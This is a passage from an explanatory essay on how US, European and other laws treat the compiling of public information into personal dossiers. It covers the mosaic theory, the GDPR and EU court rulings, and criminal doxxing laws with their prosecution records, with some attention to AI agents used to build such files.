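The First Amendment objections mostly don't apply when the government compiles the information, because officials have no free-speech right to keep files on citizens. The relevant protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts traditionally held that watching someone in public isn't a search, however many facts the police record.

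In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court departed from that approach. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a month of movements reveals things that no single trip does, such as whether someone is a regular churchgoer or a heavy drinker. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. It turns the aggregation effect into a constitutional rule under which a series of lawful observations can add up to a search.

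The Supreme Court has never fully adopted the theory, but its 2018 ruling on warrants for phone location records, *Carpenter v. United States*, relied on similar reasoning. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to planes that photographed most of Baltimore during daylight, because police could combine the images with other data to work out who people were and where they went. Critics such as the law professor Orin Kerr object that the theory gives police no clear line, since an officer may not know on which day, or with which added database, lawful observation becomes a search.

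In June 2026, the Court avoided some of that difficulty in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to Just Security, the decision extended *Carpenter* to even short periods of location history because one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be revealing. Judges therefore don't need the mosaic theory to protect a single sensitive trip. They would still need it to protect the health officer, whose choir page and board minutes reveal something only in combination. Extending the theory to those sources would be a large step, since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned records that the government forced a company to hand over, while anyone can read a choir's website. Courts are also still working out what makes a warrant valid. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* describes a request to find the warrant in *Chatrie* too broad.

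In *Carpenter*, the Court was worried about what location records reveal, and they reveal the same things whether an agency demands them or buys them. This weakens federal agencies' argument that the ruling doesn't cover data they buy. But a ban on purchases would stop the government from buying data that any private company can buy. Just Security reports that several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing histories.

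Older law offers some protection against political files. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor protesters and civil rights groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the program because the plaintiffs had shown no injury more specific than being discouraged from speaking. The students who sued over visa revocations had a stronger case because the government had already arrested people like them.

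Two years after *Laird*, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The rule applies to keeping records, so an agency can violate it before anyone publishes or uses them. But the Act has an exception for authorized law enforcement activity, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. It also doesn't bind the health officer's county.

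The intelligence agencies' main safeguard for purchased data is a 2024 policy of extra protection for "sensitive" datasets. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains enough information about Americans, or reveals enough of their routines, to qualify. An agency could correctly classify two datasets as not sensitive and then have a language model combine them into a record of where someone spends every Tuesday evening.

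## How European and other laws treat compiled public information

An American court would consider each fact in the angry parent's file separately, but if the health officer worked in Belgium, her lawyer could start by challenging the file as a whole. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It has no general exception for public facts, so a name published in a concert programme is still personal data.

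The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes its collection, consultation, storage and "alignment or combination". Compiling a file is therefore itself regulated, and whoever decides to do so needs a legal basis before starting, even if nobody else will ever read the file.

### What a compiler needs under the GDPR

The regulation offers six legal bases for processing personal data. The health officer won't consent to the file, and the parent has no contract, legal duty, emergency or official task that would require the file. The remaining basis, "legitimate interests", applies only if the parent has a lawful interest, he needs the data to pursue it, and the health officer's interests and rights do not outweigh his.

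He has a legitimate interest in learning why she closed the school. He needs the health board's minutes for that, but he doesn't need to know where she sings on Tuesdays. Collecting the name of her daughter's school is even harder to justify, because the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight. The test resembles David Douglas's condition for justified doxxing, but it applies to collecting a fact as well as publishing it.

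Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sex life. Anyone compiling such data generally needs the person's explicit consent or a specific exception. One exception covers facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, such as the opinions in a candidate's speeches. It wouldn't cover an accusation of heavy drinking made by the candidate's former husband.

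Inferences can fall into these categories too. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation and therefore needs the stricter protection. The same reasoning could apply to much of what an AI agent infers about a person.

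Anyone who gets personal data from a source other than the person it describes must also tell that person, normally within a month, what they hold, where it came from and why they want it. Few rules would disrupt opposition research more. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 for breaking this rule. Bisnode had copied data on millions of business owners from public registers but emailed a notice only to the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had, arguing that writing to the other six million or so would cost too much. More than 12,000 of those it emailed objected to the company's use of their data.

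A compiler doesn't have to notify the person being researched if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the work. A campaign researching a rival would surely rely on this exception, though it would still have to protect the rival's rights in other ways.

Once the health officer knows about a file, she can ask for a copy and object to it. The compiler must then stop using the data unless he can show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. She can use these rights only if she knows who has the file, and the note left in her mailbox was unsigned.

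### Lindqvist and Google Spain

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish parish church, made web pages for people preparing for confirmation. She described the jobs and hobbies of 18 colleagues, listed some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but prosecutors still charged her.

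In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that identifying people on a web page counts as processing their data. It treated a mention of a colleague's injured foot as health data. Lindqvist couldn't claim the exemption for personal and household activities, the court held, because anyone on the internet could read her pages. It left Swedish judges to weigh her freedom of expression against her colleagues' privacy.

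If the law covers a friendly page about church colleagues, it also covers a dossier posted to expose someone. But under the same ruling, a choir would also need a legal basis for posting a list of its singers.

*Google Spain* (2014), the case about the old newspaper notice of a man's debt, extended these duties to a company that only helps people find what others have published. The Court of Justice held that a search engine company is responsible for its own processing. When someone searches for a person's name, the company may have to leave out links to information that is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even if the original page is lawful and stays online, as the newspaper's notice did.

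In *Google Spain*, the court was concerned that searching for a name lets anyone build "a more or less detailed profile" from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about rap sheets, but *Google Spain* binds a private company. An AI agent that writes the profile does more than a search engine that lists links, so its developer would struggle to argue in Europe that the model merely repeats public information.

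The ruling gives less protection to people in public life, because the public's interest in finding information about them can outweigh their privacy. It also covers only searches for a person's name, so someone who searched for the choir's rehearsals would still find the church hall.

### Who can claim an exemption

A private individual can look up a child's new doctor without complying with the GDPR, because the household exemption covers purely personal activities. A file on a stranger is less clearly personal. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took on the names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances of people they visited, because preaching extends beyond the note-taker's private life. By the same reasoning, the angry parent probably couldn't claim the exemption for a file he compiled to confront the health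 officer, although a file that never left his laptop would be a closer case.

The household exemption would not protect the AI company in any case. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The company could argue that it only follows its customers' instructions, which would leave customers with most of the responsibility. That argument is weaker when the company's agent chooses which pages to read and what to infer from them.

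Newsrooms rely on a different exemption, the one for journalism. The GDPR leaves each member state to write its own version, so reporters may have more freedom in some countries than in others. People who aren't professional journalists can also qualify. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a man who had filmed police officers in a Latvian station and posted the video on YouTube might be covered, if his only purpose was to inform the public. A campaign could make the same argument for a report on a rival's votes, but it would have more trouble defending a private database of donors' personality traits this way.

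The clearest European ruling on compiled public records concerns Finland, where anyone can look up what other people earn. In 2002 a Finnish newspaper published the income details of 1.2 million people, about a third of the country's taxpayers, and a related company later sold the data by text message. Finnish authorities banned publication on that scale. The companies challenged the ban at the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU. In 2017 the court ruled by 15 votes to 2 that the ban did not violate their right to free expression. The judges accepted that the records were public but saw no public interest in publishing them in bulk with almost no analysis.

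Finnish newspapers still publish the incomes of the country's top earners every year. The ruling therefore allows newspapers to select records for a news story. An opposition dossier with ten well-chosen tax records might also pass the test that a list of 1.2 million names failed, even though a selective file can be more harmful than a bulk list.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The part on AI has since become law. The part on the GDPR would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for an organization that could realistically identify the person. It would also have confirmed that companies can use legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and running AI.

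Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends partly on the time and money needed to identify them with available technology. An agent that can name the owner of an account for $1 to $4 should therefore bring more pseudonymous posts under the law, even without new legislation. Under the proposed new definition, however, a data broker that couldn't identify the people in its location records could have treated those records as anonymous, even if its customers could name those people.

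EU governments resisted, and by May 21, 2026, the draft they were negotiating in the Council had dropped both the new definition of personal data and the provision on AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Europe's data protection authorities had also objected, arguing that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the same change to an earlier draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

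The German law firm Noerr considers the Commission's definition right in principle. Its *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* describes a further Council draft of June 10 and reports substantial differences between the Commission and the Council, with no decisive progress. The rules for someone compiling a dossier had not changed by then.

### Criminal laws against doxxing

The GDPR mainly works through regulators and fines. Several countries have also made doxxing a crime.

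| Law | Conduct | State of mind or risk | Data that were already public | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 126a (2021) | Spreading someone's data in public | Must be likely, and evidently meant, to expose the person to a crime such as assault | Covered | 2 years, or 3 if the data weren't public |
| Netherlands, article 285d (2024) | Obtaining, spreading or providing data | Purpose of frightening people, seriously bothering them or hindering their work | Covered | 2 years, plus a third for victims in some professions |
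| Australia, two federal offenses (2024) | Publishing or distributing data online or by phone | Reasonable people would find it menacing or harassing | Not excluded | 6 years, or 7 if it targets a group by race, religion or a similar trait |
| Hong Kong, section 64 (2021) | Disclosing data without consent | Intent to cause harm, or recklessness about it | Covered | 2 years, or 5 if harm results |

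Germany passed its law because of "enemy lists", which extremists circulate with hints that the people named might get a visit. Police knew of 27 such lists in July 2021, according to a research note from the German parliament. Lohse (2021) told legislators that the lists left people feeling insecure and defenseless. In written evidence on the same bill, Wuttke (2021) objected that it would let people compile a list in secret or send it to a small group, while criminalizing some harmless publications. Legislators partly addressed the second problem by requiring that the publication be evidently meant to endanger someone. They did not address the first, so a person who compiles a file on the health officer and keeps it private commits no crime under section 126a.

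The Dutch law is broader because it covers obtaining data as well as spreading it. In Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Dutch government noted that doxxing often relies on information openly available online, such as an employer's name on LinkedIn, which someone might combine with other public sources for a hate campaign. Victims had reported strangers sharing the routes and times of their dog walks, information much like the details of a weekly choir rehearsal.

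A single act is enough for a conviction, and prosecutors do not have to show that it frightened anyone. If the angry parent lived in the Netherlands and looked up the rehearsal times in order to scare the health officer, he would have committed the offense before he wrote the note. Prosecutors would have to prove his purpose, but the note in her mailbox reading "Tuesdays, seven to nine" would be good evidence of it.

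A Hong Kong court has rejected the defense that the data were public. The defendant had reposted someone's details in a WhatsApp group with negative comments and argued that the details came from the public Register of Nurses. The magistrate convicted him, according to *Four Years On* (2026) by the city's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD). In another case, a man exposed a stranger's child in the way the health officer might fear for her daughter. He posted flyers with the seven-year-old's name, grade and school near the school and wore the details on a T-shirt, and the court jailed him for 14 days.

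### Prosecutions and their results

Berlin has published unusually detailed figures on section 126a. Its police recorded 108 cases between 2022 and 2024 and solved 15 (14%). Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Doxxing (§ 126a StGB) im Land Berlin* (2025), the city government's answer to a member of the state parliament, also covers what prosecutors did with cases. They opened 144 proceedings between 2021 and June 12, 2025, 69 of them initially without a named suspect. The other 75 had led to three indictments and four penalty orders, which are convictions without a trial. None of the orders included prison time.

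Some proceedings were still open, and prosecutors had passed others to different offices, so the final number of convictions may be higher. It is hard to tell whether Berlin is typical. Germany's federal government told legislators in 2023 that it had no data on investigations under the section, according to the Bundestag's *Straf- und Ermittlungsverfahren nach § 126a des Strafgesetzbuchs* (2023).

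Dutch prosecutors expected about 1,500 doxxing cases a year. One senator questioned the basis for that figure during a debate in the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. For a first offender with one victim, the prosecutors' sentencing guideline, published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2023), recommends only 60 hours of community service and a one-week suspended prison sentence, even if the doxxing had its intended effect.

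Openbaar Ministerie's *Prosecutor demands 2 months in prison in doxing case* (2024) reports that in November 2024, prosecutors asked for two months in prison for a man who had posted a prosecutor's photograph, address and phone number on X. He posted them on December 22 and 23, 2023, about a week before the law took effect, so the case presumably depended on the posts staying online afterwards.

Hong Kong reports the largest effect. The PCPD's staff found 1,134 doxxing cases through online searches in 2022 and nine in 2025, a fall of more than 99%. But complaints from the public fell by only 53% over the same period, from 630 to 299. Doxxing may have moved into private chats that the staff can't search, or victims may have become more willing to complain. The law also can't explain all of the decline, because much of the earlier doxxing grew out of the 2019 protests, which the authorities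 had suppressed by other means.

### Officials, reporters and repression

Critics fear that governments will use these laws to protect themselves, and Hong Kong is the obvious place to look for evidence. Protesters there had often published police officers' details before the legislature passed the doxxing amendments, a year after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. A column in the state-owned China Daily (2026) praised the privacy commissioner's power to investigate and prosecute cases without involving the police. In 2021 an industry group that included Google, Facebook and Twitter warned that companies might stop offering services in the city if their local staff could face prosecution over users' posts.

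The cases the PCPD has publicized mostly involve private quarrels. In August 2026 it arrested a man who had allegedly targeted someone since they competed in the same boxing tournament, according to the PCPD's *A 29-year-old Male Arrested for Suspected Doxxing of a Competitor* (2026). The PCPD's *Two Men Arrested for Suspected Doxxing Arising from Monetary Disputes* (2026) reports that two men arrested in March had fallen out with an estate agent over money. The ordinance has a defense for news reporting in the public interest. The PCPD concludes that it has reduced doxxing without harming free speech.

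These cases are some evidence against the charge of repression, but the PCPD chose which ones to publicize. They also can't show what people have stopped publishing in a city where, according to the UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), authorities made 69 more national security arrests in 2025. An earlier Hong Kong case gives reporters a better reason to worry. In 2021 a court convicted the journalist Bao Choy after she used the public vehicle register to trace cars for a documentary about a mob attack on protesters and train passengers. The application form asked for her purpose and had no option for journalism, so the court found that she had made a false statement. Hong Kong's highest court overturned the conviction in 2023.

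European governments and businesspeople have used privacy law against reporters too. In 2018 Romania's data protection authority invoked the GDPR to demand that RISE Project, an investigative journalism group, reveal how it had obtained material about a powerful politician, mentioning fines of up to €20 million. In 2020 a Hungarian court ordered *Forbes* to withdraw an issue listing the country's richest people after the owners of an energy drink company complained under the GDPR. French legislators tried to punish people who, intending harm, helped others identify police officers. Journalists feared the offense would stop them from filming the police, and the Constitutional Council struck it down in 2021 as too vague.

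The Dutch government says its offense can't apply to reporters because they don't intend to intimidate anyone. Germany's section 126a has a clause that protects journalism and research into extremists, though Hoven and Rostalski (2024) note in *Diskursverbesserung durch Diskursverkürzung* that critics saw the law early on as an intrusion into open debate. Australia's offenses have no exemption for journalists or whistleblowers, which Sydney Criminal Lawyers criticizes in *Criminal Offences Relating to Doxxing in Australia are Broader than Required*. The law firm Moray & Agnew answers in *Doxxing privacy laws with criminal implications* that reasonable people wouldn't normally consider media reporting menacing.

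That is probably true of most articles, but it gives a reporter little reassurance during an investigation. The police can seize a laptop before a court decides what its owner intended. An official who feels harassed by true stories about his expenses may sincerely believe that the reporter wants to hinder his work. An explicit exemption would protect reporters better than an intent requirement alone, if it also covered the research behind a story.

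### A user with a model in another country

The GDPR applies to people outside the EU if they monitor the behavior of people inside it, so it could apply to the foreign Claude user who compiled files on members of the European Parliament. But regulators would have little hope of collecting a fine from an anonymous person. They have struggled to collect even from Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from billions of photographs on public web pages. By 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, maintained that the GDPR didn't apply to it and kept operating.

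Police have to learn that a file exists, find out who made it and then get another country to cooperate. If whoever made it used a downloaded model, no AI company has records for police to request. In April 2026 the Dutch justice minister answered questions about a website that listed personal details of hundreds of people, some of them children, for use in extortion. He explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Michon-Derkzen (VVD)* (2026) that the authorities can't always find out who hosts a foreign site, and that requests to other governments take a long time and depend on their willingness to help. Dutch police don't search for doxxing systematically because they lack the staff to do that for every crime.

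The threat of punishment is correspondingly small. In Berlin, about 5% of the proceedings had led to an indictment or penalty order by mid-2025. Suppose victims report one file in ten and a convicted compiler pays €3,000 (both figures are invented). The expected penalty is then €15 a file, about what Paleka's agent spent to match a professional investigator. It is close to zero for someone abroad. The angry parent has more to fear, because he lives in the same county as the health officer and she might guess who he is.

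Removing published information is easier than finding the person who published it. In the first eight months of Hong Kong's law, the commissioner sent 774 notices to 14 platforms, and about 90% of the posts came down (Cheung, 2022, *Hong Kong's privacy watchdog takes down 90 per cent of social media*). Only six people were arrested in the same period. EU law also requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and with a judge's permission, a Dutch prosecutor can order a provider to block data. These removal powers do not affect a file that stays on someone's computer.

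European law can make such a file harder to compile, because the GDPR also binds the organizations whose pages an agent reads. These organizations may publish only the personal data they need to. A Belgian health board would have to consider whether its minutes should mention the health officer's evenings.
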